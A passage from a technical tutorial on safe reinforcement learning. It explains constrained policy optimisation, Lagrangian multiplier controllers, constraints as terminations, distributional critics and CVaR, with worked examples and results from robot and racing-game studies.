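*Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), usually called CPO, avoids a slowly moving multiplier by building the limit into each policy update. The algorithm uses data from the current policy $\pi_k$ to predict the cost of a nearby policy $\pi$:

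$$J_C(\pi) \approx J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[A_C\bigr]$$

The average is over states from the current policy and actions from the new one. CPO then looks for the policy with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted cost is within the limit. It searches only inside a *trust region*, a set of policies whose action probabilities are close to the current policy's, because the predictions become less accurate for policies further from the current one.

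Suppose the learner in the example takes the risky action 15% of the time. CPO can raise this to 20% and stop there. If the learner starts at 50%, the trust region may contain no policy that meets the budget. The usual fallback is a recovery step that ignores reward and only reduces cost.

The paper proves a bound on how far one update can exceed the limit. The version with the strictest guarantee takes very small steps when the discount factor is near 1, so the practical algorithm uses a fixed trust region and satisfies the limit only approximately. *Absolute State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization* (2024), which extends the approach to limits on individual states, notes that approximation errors can push even a recovery step over the limit. Its algorithm therefore checks each update and shrinks it if necessary.

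CPO is more complex than simple Lagrangian methods but hasn't clearly outperformed them. Much of the evidence comes from Safety Gym, an OpenAI benchmark in which simulated robots perform tasks such as reaching goals and pressing buttons while avoiding hazards. Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison on Safety Gym in which simple Lagrangian algorithms did as well as CPO or better. Safety Gym is no longer maintained, but its successor, Safety-Gymnasium, includes all its tasks, according to *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025).

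### Better controllers for the multiplier

Stooke and colleagues kept the Lagrangian method and changed how the multiplier moves. Their rule comes from PID control, a standard industrial technique whose initials stand for proportional, integral and derivative:

$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ K_P\, g + K_I \sum g + K_D\, \Delta g\right)$$

The excess cost is $g = J_C - d$, and $\Delta g$ is its latest change. The sum term is the ordinary multiplier. The first term, which is proportional to $g$, raises the penalty as soon as the cost goes over budget and removes the increase as soon as the cost is back within budget. The last term responds to the trend in the excess cost, measured by $\Delta g$. In the spring equation, the proportional term adds friction, so the oscillations die out.

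On a Safety Gym task where a four-legged robot presses buttons under a cost limit of 200, the ordinary multiplier produced oscillations throughout training. PID control damped them and greatly reduced violations.

In an independent test, however, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference in performance between PID control and an ordinary multiplier, even after substantial tuning. Both were used with TRPO, an older trust-region method related to PPO.

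Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, blame PID's sensitivity to its three settings. Their replacement, active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), estimates how much the cost is drifting for reasons other than the multiplier and corrects for the drift. It also replaces the fixed limit with a target that starts at the current cost and slides down to the limit. If the initial cost $x_0$ is steady, the target after $t$ updates is

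$$d + (x_0 - d)(1 + ct)\,e^{-ct}$$

In the running example, with $x_0 = 0.05$ and $c = 0.1$, the target is still 0.026 after 20 updates. The method therefore allows some early violations in exchange for a smoother approach.

Zhang and colleagues tested it on two simulated tasks, pushing a box with a car and driving a race car to a goal. The base algorithms were DDPG and TD3, which reuse stored experience, and PPO and TRPO, which learn only from fresh data. The table gives the percentage of training in which the cost was over its limit.

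| Task and base algorithm | Ordinary multiplier | PID | ADRC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Box pushing, PPO | 68 | 62 | 42 |
| Box pushing, TRPO | 55 | 45 | 29 |
| Box pushing, DDPG | 66 | 52 | 47 |
| Box pushing, TD3 | 81 | 70 | 41 |
| Race car, PPO | 81 | 72 | 47 |
| Race car, TRPO | 64 | 49 | 34 |
| Race car, DDPG | 71 | 72 | 68 |
| Race car, TD3 | 75 | 73 | 71 |

ADRC has the lowest rate in every row, but only by a small margin for the race car with DDPG and TD3. Some results also vary widely between runs. For the race car with PPO, the standard deviation is about 20 percentage points for all three methods. Even the best result in the table is over the limit for 29% of training.

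On a task that limits a swimming robot's speed, the final ADRC policies broke the limit 14% of the time with PPO and 12% with TRPO, compared with 28% and 38% for the PID policies.

A designer should still expect to tune ADRC. The paper presents it as a way to avoid manual tuning and derives a safe lower bound for one setting, but its tests show that other settings matter. On the race-car task with PPO, changing one control gain from 0.01 to 1 raised the violation rate from 20% to 70%, though even the poor choice stayed below PID's 79%.

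### A penalty that grows with the excess

Another way to damp the oscillation is to subtract a quadratic term when the policy is over budget. The result is an *augmented Lagrangian*:

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d) - \frac{\beta}{2}\,\max\bigl(0,\ J_C(\pi) - d\bigr)^2$$

In the running example, the ordinary method switches from always taking the risky action to never taking it as the multiplier $\lambda$ rises past 130. With the quadratic term, the best policy for a $\lambda$ somewhat below 130 exceeds the budget by $(130 - \lambda)/\beta$. If $\beta$ is 1,000 and $\lambda$ is 120, the excess is 0.01, so the learner takes the risky action 40% of the time. As $\lambda$ approaches 130, that share falls smoothly towards 20%.

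Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined this objective with PPO in *PPO-EAL*. Their fuller version also adjusts the multiplier according to the latest change in cost. They call this momentum, but it works like the proportional term in PID control.

The hardest simulated task was walking with ANYmal-C, a four-legged robot. The constraints limited how often the joints could exceed set positions, speeds and torques. P3O, one of the baselines, uses a fixed penalty on the excess, while PPO-AL is an earlier augmented Lagrangian method.

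| Method | Position (limit 1%) | Speed (limit 0.1%) | Torque (limit 0.005%) | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPO, no limits | 8.3% | 0.40% | 0.014% | 27.2 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.78% | 0.076% | 0.0043% | 27.1 |
| P3O | 0.17% | 0.11% | 0.0013% | 25.7 |
| PPO-AL | 0.71% | 0.13% | 0.011% | 26.9 |
| PPO-EAL with momentum | 0.84% | 0.081% | 0.0036% | 27.6 |

PPO-Lagrangian also met all three limits, and the new method earned only about 2% more reward. The difference was much larger on a robot-arm reaching task, where PPO-Lagrangian scored 18.7 and PPO-EAL with momentum scored 33.7. But P3O and PPO-AL did about as well as PPO-EAL on that task, again within the limits.

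The walking results also depend on the random seed, the number that determines a run's random events. Ding and colleagues trained the momentum version with five seeds. Two runs met every limit, one missed narrowly and two failed. The figures in the table come from one of the two successful runs, so they overstate how reliably the method works.

### Constraints as terminations

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, dispensed with both the multiplier and the cost critic. Their method, *constraints as terminations*, takes away part of the learner's future reward whenever it breaks a constraint. The fraction lost is a termination probability:

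$$\delta = \max_i\ p_i^{\max}\,\operatorname{clip}\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\ 0,\ 1\right)$$

Here $c_i^+$ is how much the robot exceeds constraint $i$, and $c_i^{\max}$ is a running average of the largest recent excess. The designer sets $p_i^{\max}$, the highest termination probability for that constraint.

The simulated robot continues after a violation, but the program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by $1-\delta$. This gives the same average return as ending the episode with probability $\delta$. Adding it to an existing PPO program takes a few lines of code.

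Suppose a robot's expected future return is 4 and it exceeds its torque limit by half the recent maximum. If $p^{\max}$ is 0.25, then $\delta$ is 0.125 and the violation lowers the expected return by 0.5. The same violation lowers it by more as the robot improves, because the robot has more future reward to lose. Rewards have to be positive for this to work. If they were negative, termination would raise the return, as it did for the robot on the ledge.

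Dividing by the recent maximum puts torques, speeds and forces on the same scale. The formula takes the largest term instead of the sum, so a designer can add constraints without retuning the others. *Phase-Gated Constrained Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End Capture and Detumbling of Non-Cooperative Targets* (2026), which applies the method to catching tumbling objects, points out this advantage. The drawback is that a robot that breaks five constraints gets the same penalty as one that breaks only the worst of the five.

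Constraints with $p^{\max} = 1$ are called hard because a violation as large as the recent maximum removes all later reward. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) describes them as allowing no trade-off against return, which is true of an action that is certain to cause such a violation. But a policy can still trade a small chance of one for more reward, because the most it can lose is the rest of its return.

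In the running example, termination removes no reward, because failure already earns nothing and ends the episode. The risky action still averages 9.5 against 3 for the safe one, so the learner takes it every time. Constraints as terminations suit long tasks with steady positive rewards. The designer sets termination probabilities instead of a failure budget.

Chane-Sane and colleagues used the method to train Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, with more than 60 constraint terms. They treated collisions and heavy footfalls as hard constraints. For the rest, they raised $p^{\max}$ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. On flat ground in simulation, the policy exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, compared with 8% for their version of P3O, and earned about 15% more reward. When they made every constraint hard, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some constraint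 and so it never received a useful reward.

Leziart, Morisawa and Kanehiro, in *Learning Humanoid Loco-manipulation with Constraints as Terminations*, applied the method to the H1 humanoid, keeping most of the original settings. Their walking task needed only two reward terms, one for following commands and one for limiting torque. Constraints covered joint limits, posture, step timing and how high the feet rose. The foot-height constraint was off for the first 20% of training and reached full strength at 70%, so that the robot could learn to walk first.

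They also trained the H1 to carry a box from one pillar to another with a single policy. That task needed several more rewards to guide the robot through picking up the box, turning, walking and releasing it. The constraints replaced most of the penalties for bad movement, but the designers still had to describe the task itself. All of this was in simulation, and they left tests on a real H1 to future work.

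### What a budget does not guarantee

When a budget limits only the average cost, individual episodes can still go far over it. *Saute RL* reports how far they go over in a Safety Gym task where a car drives to a goal. The paper's own method gives the learner its remaining budget as an extra observation. The figures are for policies that were still being trained.

| Method | Average cost | Cost exceeded in 10% of episodes | Cost exceeded in 1% of episodes |
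| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limit | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| CPO | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO, ordinary multiplier | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| TRPO, PID multiplier | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| Sauté | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

PID control reduced the average cost by almost a third, but its worst 1% of episodes were worse than those of the learner with no limit. A designer who cares about the worst episodes has to constrain them directly, for instance with a limit on CVaR.

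The algorithm raises the penalty only after failures exceed the limit, so violations during training are part of the method. On a real machine, the first few hundred updates could cause the damage that the limit was supposed to prevent.

If the budget is zero, the excess cost can never be negative, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Suppose the learner in the example has settled on the safe action but still tries the risky one 1% of the time to explore. It fails once in 2,000 episodes on average, and each failure raises the multiplier slightly, with no upper limit. If the program divides the combined advantage by $1+\lambda$, a multiplier of 10,000 leaves the reward with about a ten-thousandth of its original weight, so the learner gets almost no training signal for doing its task well. A budget the learner cannot meet has the same effect.

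A cap on the multiplier prevents this, but once the multiplier reaches the cap, the method becomes a fixed penalty. Latyshev and colleagues used a near-zero budget of 0.1, which they describe as a balance between allowing enough exploration for the agent to learn and keeping the final policy safe. Ding and colleagues also had trouble with very tight limits. When they cut the torque limit on the walking robot from 0.005% of the time to 0.001%, both versions of their method exceeded the limit.

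If every violation matters, the system needs a check while it runs. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) surveys the options. Shields reject or replace actions that would break a formal safety rule, and predictive filters adjust them using a model of the system. Other designs switch to a trusted backup controller. Each needs something constrained training doesn't, such as an accurate model or a backup already shown to be safe.

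### Results on real robots

Most published hardware tests use robots trained in simulation, so violations during training did no physical harm. These tests show whether a policy that met its limits in simulation also behaves well on a real robot.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the Solo-12 robot on real stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. They trained four policies and gave each ten attempts at each obstacle. The robot succeeded in 79% of attempts and exceeded its torque limit 0.5% of the time, the same rate as on flat ground in simulation. It often would not climb the stairs sideways and succeeded in only 43% of those attempts.

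A second version made following the walking command a constraint, so that standing still also reduced future reward. Success on the sideways stairs doubled to 85% and overall success rose to 91%, but the torque violation rate more than tripled, to 1.7%. The researchers compared only variants of their own method on the real robot, so the test doesn't show whether a multiplier would have worked as well. The robot relied on external cameras to map the terrain.

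In *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025) later used the same method to limit how hard a robot's feet hit the ground. They trained a basic movement policy under that constraint, then a second policy that directed it towards targets. The combined system stayed within the limit, even though the second policy had no constraints of its own. They ran it on a real Solo-12, but tested the H1 humanoid only in simulation.

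Ding and colleagues tested Lagrangian methods by training a robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft. The training constraint allowed the contact force to exceed 15 newtons at most 0.2% of the time. Over 20 real-world tests, PPO-EAL succeeded in 80% and ordinary PPO in 30%. Among successful attempts, the average peak force was 53 newtons for PPO, 29 for PPO-EAL and 22 for the version with momentum.

Those peaks are all above 15 newtons, but the policy may still have stayed within its limit, because a limit on how often the force is too high allows brief spikes of any size. If a spike of 29 newtons could damage the gear, the designer would need a cost that grows with the force, or a separate limit on the peak. The comparison left out PPO-Lagrangian, so the improvement may come from having any force limit at all. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints are soft and that success on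 hardware depends heavily on an accurate simulator. They plan to add a safety shield.

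## Predicting the whole range of returns instead of the average

A limit on average cost still allows individual episodes to go far over it, and an ordinary critic can't show how likely that is because it predicts only an average. A distributional critic predicts the probability of each level of return. Most systems that use one then average the prediction before choosing an action, so they remain risk-neutral. Designers still use distributional critics because the trained policies often score higher, for reasons that researchers have only partly explained.

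### The distributional Bellman equation

Most critics learn from the *Bellman equation*, which splits the value of an action into the reward for the current step and the value of what follows:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}[R(s,a)] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[Q(S',A')]$$

Here $S'$ and $A'$ are the next state and action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over chance. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on a version without the averages:

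$$Z(s,a) \overset{D}{=} R(s,a) + \gamma Z(S',A')$$

$Z(s,a)$ is the return itself, which varies from run to run, and the $D$ means that both sides have the same distribution. So the return from an action is distributed like the reward for this step plus the discounted return from whatever state and action come next.

Suppose the risky action from the earlier example comes one step later, after a guaranteed reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Discounting shrinks the possible returns of 10 and −100 to 9 and −90, and adding the reward shifts them to 10 and −89. Their probabilities remain 95% and 5%. The average is 5.05, which matches the ordinary equation's $1 + 0.9 \times 4.5$.

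The spread of the return distribution comes from randomness in the task and in the policy's actions. It doesn't measure uncertainty in the critic's estimates, and a critic can predict a narrow distribution that is completely wrong.

For a fixed policy, Bellemare and colleagues proved that applying the equation repeatedly makes any starting guess converge to the true distribution. If the policy is improving at the same time, the averages still converge but the distributions may not. In one of their examples, one action always returns 0 and another returns 1 or −1 with equal probability. Both average 0, so some tie-breaking rules switch between the actions forever, and the predicted distribution keeps changing as well. This doesn't harm a risk-neutral learner, but if a learner used the worst outcomes to judge risk, its estimates would keep changing.

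### Bins, quantiles and IQN

A network can't output an arbitrary distribution, so the designer has to choose how to represent one. C51, the algorithm in the 2017 paper, uses 51 fixed returns, or bins, evenly spaced from −10 to 10. The network outputs a probability for each.

C51 computes a training target by discounting all 51 returns and adding the reward to each. The resulting returns no longer line up with the bins, so C51 splits each one's probability between the two nearest bins. For example, with a reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, a return of 2 becomes 2.98. The bin at 2.8 gets 55% of that return's probability and the bin at 3.2 gets 45%, which keeps the average at 2.98. The network then learns to match these probabilities using a loss common in classification.

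Returns outside the range count toward the nearest end bin. That suited Atari programs, which clip rewards, but it would understate the failure penalty in the safe-or-risky example. A return of −100 would count as −10, so the risky action would appear to average 9 instead of 4.5. It would still appear to average 9 if the penalty were raised to 1,000. A designer who uses fixed bins has to choose a range that includes the worst return.

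Dabney, Rowland and colleagues (2017), in *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression*, fixed the probabilities instead and learned the returns. Their algorithm, QR-DQN, outputs $N$ returns for each action, each representing an equal share of the probability. With $N = 5$, these are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles. The 10% quantile is the return that one outcome in ten falls below.

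Quantiles need no preset range, but they can miss rare outcomes. With five quantiles, all of them would settle at 10 for the risky action, because only 5% of its outcomes are failures. With the 200 that Dabney and colleagues used on Atari, ten would settle at −100 and the average would be exactly 4.5. If the failure rate were 0.2%, even the lowest of the 200 would settle at 10, because it represents the 0.25% quantile.

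An *implicit quantile network*, or IQN, takes the quantile level as an extra input and outputs the corresponding return, so the same network can estimate the 10% quantile, the 1% quantile or any other. Han and Feng (2026) train one in *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* by drawing random levels between 0 and 1 for both the prediction and the target, then comparing every prediction with every target. The average return is the network's average output over random levels.

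### One quantile update by hand

Squared error teaches a network to predict an average. To learn a quantile, the network needs a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. For a prediction $\theta$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ and an observed return $z$, the *quantile loss* is

$$\rho_\tau(z-\theta) = \begin{cases} \tau\,(z-\theta) & \text{if } z \ge \theta \\ (1-\tau)\,(\theta - z) & \text{if } z < \theta \end{cases}$$

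Raising $\theta$ by a small amount reduces the loss at rate $\tau$ when the return is above it and increases the loss at rate $1-\tau$ when the return is below it. The average slope is therefore

$$(1-\tau)\,P(Z<\theta) - \tau\,P(Z\ge\theta) = P(Z<\theta) - \tau$$

The slope is zero when a fraction $\tau$ of returns falls below $\theta$, which is the definition of the quantile. Moving against the slope gives the update

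$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\bigl(\tau - \mathbf{1}[\,r + \gamma z' < \theta\,]\bigr)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $z'$ is a return drawn from the prediction for the next state. The bracketed term is 1 if the target $r + \gamma z'$ is below the estimate and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the estimate of the 10% quantile is 4, the step size is 0.5, the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. If $z'$ is 5, the target is 5.5, so the estimate rises by $0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.05$ to 4.05. If $z'$ is 2, the target is 2.8, so the estimate falls by $0.5 \times 0.9 = 0.45$ to 3.55. A step down is nine times as large as a step up, so the steps balance when targets are above the estimate nine times as often as below it.

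A target of −89 would also lower the estimate to 3.55, because the update depends only on whether the target is above or below the estimate. A single huge penalty therefore moves the estimate much less than it would with squared error, but the critic needs many updates to learn how large the penalty is. The better of the two QR-DQN versions on Atari made the loss quadratic for errors smaller than 1, so that updates shrink as the estimate gets close to the target.

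### The original Atari results

C51 and QR-DQN changed little of DQN's network except its output layer. The 2017 papers report these scores for 57 Atari games, as percentages of a human baseline. Prioritised duelling DQN combines two earlier improvements to DQN that don't involve distributions.

| Algorithm | Median | Mean | Games won against DQN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DQN | 79% | 228% | – |
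| Prioritised duelling DQN | 172% | 592% | 44 |
| C51 | 178% | 701% | 50 |
| QR-DQN | 211% | 915% | 54 |

C51 also learned quickly. After a quarter of the usual training, it had outperformed a fully trained DQN on 45 of the games.

A few games with very high scores dominate the means. Bellemare and colleagues first reported a mean of 1010% for C51, because they had let episodes of one game, *Atlantis*, run past the standard 30-minute limit. Correcting that game's score lowered the mean to 701% and left the median unchanged. The table also uses each program's best evaluation during training, which overstates its typical performance.

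### Why these agents are still risk-neutral

C51 and QR-DQN normally choose the action whose predicted distribution has the highest average, so they would still take the risky action in the safe-or-risky example.

Later algorithms usually work the same way. In *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements*, Duan, Wang and colleagues (2023) note that their policy maximises average value, as a non-distributional one does. A distributional critic is therefore no evidence that a system avoids bad outcomes, and a reviewer has to check what the policy maximises.

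### Competing explanations for the higher scores

Bellemare and colleagues were surprised that predicting a distribution helped an agent that uses only the average. They suggested that learning a distribution might reduce the instability that arises when small changes in value estimates flip the policy from one action to another. It might also handle hidden information better, as in *Pong*, where the program's input doesn't show exactly when a point will register. Other possible reasons were that predicting 51 probabilities might help the network learn more about the game than predicting one number, or that the classification loss might be easier to minimise.

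Lyle, Castro and Bellemare (2019), in *A Comparative Analysis of Expected and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, compared ordinary and distributional learners that received the same experience. They proved that several natural distributional updates produce the same averages as the ordinary method after every step, both when the learners store a separate prediction for each state and when they compute predictions as weighted sums of fixed features. If the averages are identical, distributional learning can't reduce their variance or improve the choice of action.

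Their experiments suggested that the gain came from using neural networks. On two small tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a two-link pendulum, a linear version of DQN learned faster than linear distributional methods. The distributional methods' performance also dropped more when the researchers reduced the number of features. When a two-layer network learned the features, C51 generally outperformed DQN, although both reached the same final score on the pole task.

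Another distributional method in the same test did much worse than C51. It lacked C51's *softmax*, which turns a network's outputs into probabilities. Lyle and colleagues concluded that the gains came mainly from better learning in the network's earlier layers and from the softmax. *Distributional reinforcement learning with linear function approximation* (2019) likewise argues that a better-behaved loss function can't fully explain C51's performance.

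Imani and White found in 2018 that a distributional loss can improve the accuracy of ordinary prediction even when the features are fixed, which complicates the feature-learning explanation. Lyle and colleagues, who cite this result, ran only small experiments with networks and left open whether the extra predictions act as useful side tasks or limit overfitting.

Duan and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on *overestimation*. A learner favours actions with high estimates, and some of those estimates are high only because of error. It then uses these estimates as training targets, so the errors spread. In the original version of their algorithm, DSAC, the critic predicts the mean and standard deviation of a bell curve. The algorithm divides each update to the mean by the variance, so the estimate changes more slowly where returns are noisy. In their analysis, overestimation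 shrinks as the predicted variance grows.

The measurements support this only in part. On a simulated hopping robot, DSAC overestimated returns by about 2,200, while DDPG, an ordinary method that also has one critic, overestimated them by about 548,000. But DSAC's average error was smaller than DDPG's on only six of the twelve tasks. The two algorithms also differ in other ways, including how they explore.

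### Discarding the highest predictions

Kuznetsov and colleagues published *truncated quantile critics* (TQC) in 2020 to reduce overestimation. The method trains several quantile critics, discards the highest predictions and averages the rest.

Discarding the highest predictions is a form of pessimism about the critics' errors. If an action always returns exactly 5, any spread in the predictions is a mistake, and removing the highest ones offsets the learner's tendency to favour overestimates. A risk measure applied to the true distribution would leave the value at 5, because the return never varies.

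The two kinds of caution can overlap. If a critic predicted the risky action's distribution perfectly, dropping the top 10% of outcomes would lower its average from 4.5 to 3.9, which is the CVaR with $\alpha = 0.9$. The learner would still choose the risky action, and would switch to the safe one only if the critic dropped more than about 21% of outcomes from the top. Heavy truncation can therefore make an agent avoid risk even if the designer only meant to correct errors.

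In *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Bridge Critics*, Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several critics on five simulated robots. The baseline was soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards the policy for some randomness. TQC scored higher than SAC on all five robots, and IQN scored lower on all five. These results suggest that predicting a distribution does not guarantee better performance. TQC's advantage may come from the truncation, but TQC also uses several critics, and each result comes from only three training runs.

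DSAC-T, the refined version of DSAC, uses a different form of pessimism. It trains two distributions and uses the one with the lower mean. Duan and colleagues prefer a slight underestimate because the policy tends to avoid undervalued actions, so those errors spread less. On a simulated humanoid, DSAC-T underestimated returns by 42, whereas DSAC overestimated them by 207. The score rose from 9,074 to 10,829, though DSAC-T also included two other changes.

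### Gran Turismo Sophy

The best-known application of distributional reinforcement learning is probably Gran Turismo Sophy, a program Wurman and colleagues introduced in 2022 to play the PlayStation racing simulator *Gran Turismo*. According to *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024), it set faster lap times than the best human players and beat expert drivers in head-to-head races. Its algorithm, QR-SAC, is SAC with a critic that predicts quantiles of the return. The critic's targets combine the rewards from several steps with a prediction of the return after them.

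Racing against people requires more than speed, because a driver can gain places by barging into rivals. Sophy's reward depended on progress, leaving the course, collisions with opponents, overtaking and being overtaken. Its training scenarios varied in the number of opponents and in the cars' positions and speeds.

Vasco and colleagues used QR-SAC to train a successor to Sophy that drives from a camera view shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, plus measurements such as the car's speed. Sophy received the exact shape of the track ahead. In the successor, only the critic received this information, and the critic is not needed after training. The critic predicted 32 quantiles of the return.

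The successor drove alone on the track, so its reward has no term for hitting other cars:

| Term | Weight | What it multiplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Progress | 1 | Distance gained along the centre line |
| Leaving the course | −10 | Time with at least three tyres outside the limits, times speed |
| Touching a wall | −10 | Time in contact, times speed |
| Changing the steering angle | −3 | Size of the change in radians |
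| Steering back and forth | −5 | A score from 0 to 1 for sharp reversals |

If the program measures everything in metres and seconds, each metre driven off the course cancels ten metres of progress, because time multiplied by speed is distance. At 50 metres per second, a 0.1-second step earns about 5 for progress and loses 50 if three tyres are over the line. Cutting a corner is worthwhile only if it saves far more distance than the car drives off the course. The wall penalty removes the advantage of using the wall to change direction quickly.

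Vasco and colleagues tested the program on three combinations of track and car, each with lap times from more than 130,000 human players. The program beat the fastest human time in 94% of laps at Monza, 99.8% in Tokyo and all laps at Spa. In these tests, the simulator paused while the program chose each action. When the game ran in real time, the share at Monza fell to 69%. The program also depended on familiar conditions and couldn't complete a lap when the researchers changed the time of day.

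The paper's comparisons change the program's inputs and training setup but keep the quantile critic, so they don't show how much of the speed came from predicting a distribution.

### A warehouse-style robot

Duan and colleagues (journal version 2025) tested DSAC-T on a real Geekplus M200, a small wheeled robot. The robot had to follow a path at 0.28 metres per second while avoiding moving obstacles. Its reward penalised position errors, speed errors and large control inputs, with a heavy penalty for collisions.

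The policy learned in simulation and then ran on the robot's low-power processor 50 times a second. In the run the paper describes, an obstacle approached as the robot set off. The robot sped up to about 0.5 metres per second, turned left to pass the obstacle, then returned to the path and slowed down. The policy maximised average return, so the incentive to avoid the obstacle came from the collision penalty, not from the predicted spread of returns. The paper doesn't compare DSAC-T with an ordinary critic on the real robot.

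### What diffusion bridge critics add

DSAC's bell curve has only one peak, so it can't represent a return that is usually 10 and occasionally −100. Diffusion models, which image generators use to turn random noise into a picture in small steps, can represent much more complicated distributions. Several recent critics use them to generate possible returns.

Ding and colleagues argue that the distributions such critics predict drift back to a bell curve. Each Bellman update adds a small error, and the sum of many independent errors tends towards a bell curve whatever the true distribution looks like. The proof assumes that the errors average zero and that the discount factor is close to 1. These assumptions may not hold in practice, but a small example in the paper shows the same drift.

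The *diffusion bridge critic* starts from a quantile level instead of noise. A network turns that level into the corresponding return in five steps, so the critic learns the same mapping as IQN but in stages. A correction makes the five steps cover exactly the intended distance, and a small second loss pulls each prediction towards the matching quantile of the sampled targets.

The bridge critic scored highest on four of the five simulated robots, and TQC scored highest on the fifth. On a two-legged walker, the bridge critic scored 6,138, compared with 5,803 for TQC and 4,854 for plain SAC. Using either one step or ten instead of five lowered the scores in all three tasks where this was tested. Like TQC, the bridge critic discards its highest quantiles. The policy trains on the average of the generated returns, so the critic's extra detail improves the estimate of that average but doesn't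 make the policy cautious.

### Reading the distribution in a risk-averse way

A designer can make a distributional agent risk-averse by averaging only the worst quantiles when comparing actions. In IQN, this only requires changing the range of quantile levels that the program samples.

Han and Feng used this to move a policy from simulation to an unfamiliar environment. They trained separate IQN critics for reward and cost, and trained the policy on the averages of both, with a Lagrange multiplier on cost. After training, the program evaluated costs only at quantile levels from $\eta$ to 1, which leaves out the lowest-cost outcomes. If an action has a 5% chance of a cost of 1 and otherwise costs nothing, its average cost is 0.05. The average rises to 0.1 with $\eta = 0.5$ and to 0.5 with $\eta = 0.9$. The program started with a high $\eta$ and lowered it as it gathered data about the new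 environment.

Han and Feng tested the method on a Safety Gym navigation task with a cost budget of 10. The "deployment" environments were also simulated. Their policy averaged a cost of 8.9 and a reward of 50. A policy trained only under standard conditions had a reward of 91 but a cost of 30. SPiDR, a method that trains against a pessimistic estimate of cost, had a reward of 43 and a cost of 11. When Han and Feng started with the ordinary average instead, the cost went over budget at first and fell as the program learned about the environment.

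Predicting the whole range of returns lets a designer change the agent's tolerance for risk without retraining. But the critic's predictions assume that the agent keeps following its training policy. If that policy was risk-neutral, the predicted tail includes the outcomes of later gambles that a more cautious agent would refuse.

A risk-averse agent also relies on the part of the distribution that the critic estimates least accurately. If returns follow a bell curve, estimating the 1% quantile as precisely as the median takes about nine times as many samples, and the 0.1% quantile takes about 56 times as many. The quantile update is also slow to correct an estimate that is too low. For the 1% quantile, each upward update is only a hundredth of the step size, so undoing one unlucky downward update takes 99 upward ones.

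Most of the critic's targets are themselves predictions, so an error in the tail at one state passes back to the states before it, and there are few real failures to correct it. Han and Feng warn that when a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings, missing edge cases can make the tails inaccurate.

The format can also distort the tail. A bell curve with the risky action's true mean and standard deviation puts the 1% quantile at −51, but the true value is −100. Fixed bins cut off anything outside their range, and a limited set of quantiles can leave out rare failures.

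A designer can check a tail estimate by running the finished policy and counting. If the critic's 1% quantile for the starting state is right, about 100 of 10,000 episodes should have a discounted return below it. If 300 do, the critic underestimates the chance of bad outcomes.

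## Training for the worst cases with conditional value-at-risk

A designer who worries about the lower tail of the return distribution can make it the training objective, usually by maximising conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average return over the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes.

### Value-at-risk and CVaR

The *value-at-risk* (VaR) at level $\alpha$ is the $\alpha$-quantile of the return $Z$:

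$$\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha(Z) = \min\{z : P(Z \le z) \ge \alpha\}$$

CVaR averages all the quantiles up to that level:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(Z)\,du$$

In the safe-or-risky example with a penalty of 100, the risky action's VaR at 10% is 10, because only 5% of its outcomes are failures. It would still be 10 with a penalty of a million. CVaR does depend on the size of the penalty. When $\alpha$ is at least 0.05, the worst fraction $\alpha$ of outcomes contains all the failures and some successes, so the CVaR is

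$$\frac{0.05 \times (-100) + (\alpha - 0.05) \times 10}{\alpha} = 10 - \frac{5.5}{\alpha}$$

This gives the earlier figure of −45 at 10%, −1 at 50%, and 4.5 at 100%, where CVaR equals the average. CVaR at level 0 is the worst possible return, as *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) notes. The safe action always scores 3, so it has the higher CVaR for any $\alpha$ below about 0.79. Even a level of 50%, which ignores only the better half of the outcomes, changes the choice from the risky action to the safe one.

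### Turning CVaR into an optimisation problem

Rockafellar and Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the answer to a small maximisation problem:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z) = \max_y \left\{ y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\left[(y - Z)^+\right] \right\}$$

The term $(y-Z)^+$ is the shortfall below a target $y$, or zero if the return reaches the target. The best target is the VaR. For the risky action at the 10% level, a target of 10 gives an average shortfall of $0.05 \times 110 = 5.5$. Dividing this by 0.1 gives 55, so the total is $10 - 55 = -45$. Targets of 3 and 12 give lower totals, −48.5 and −63.

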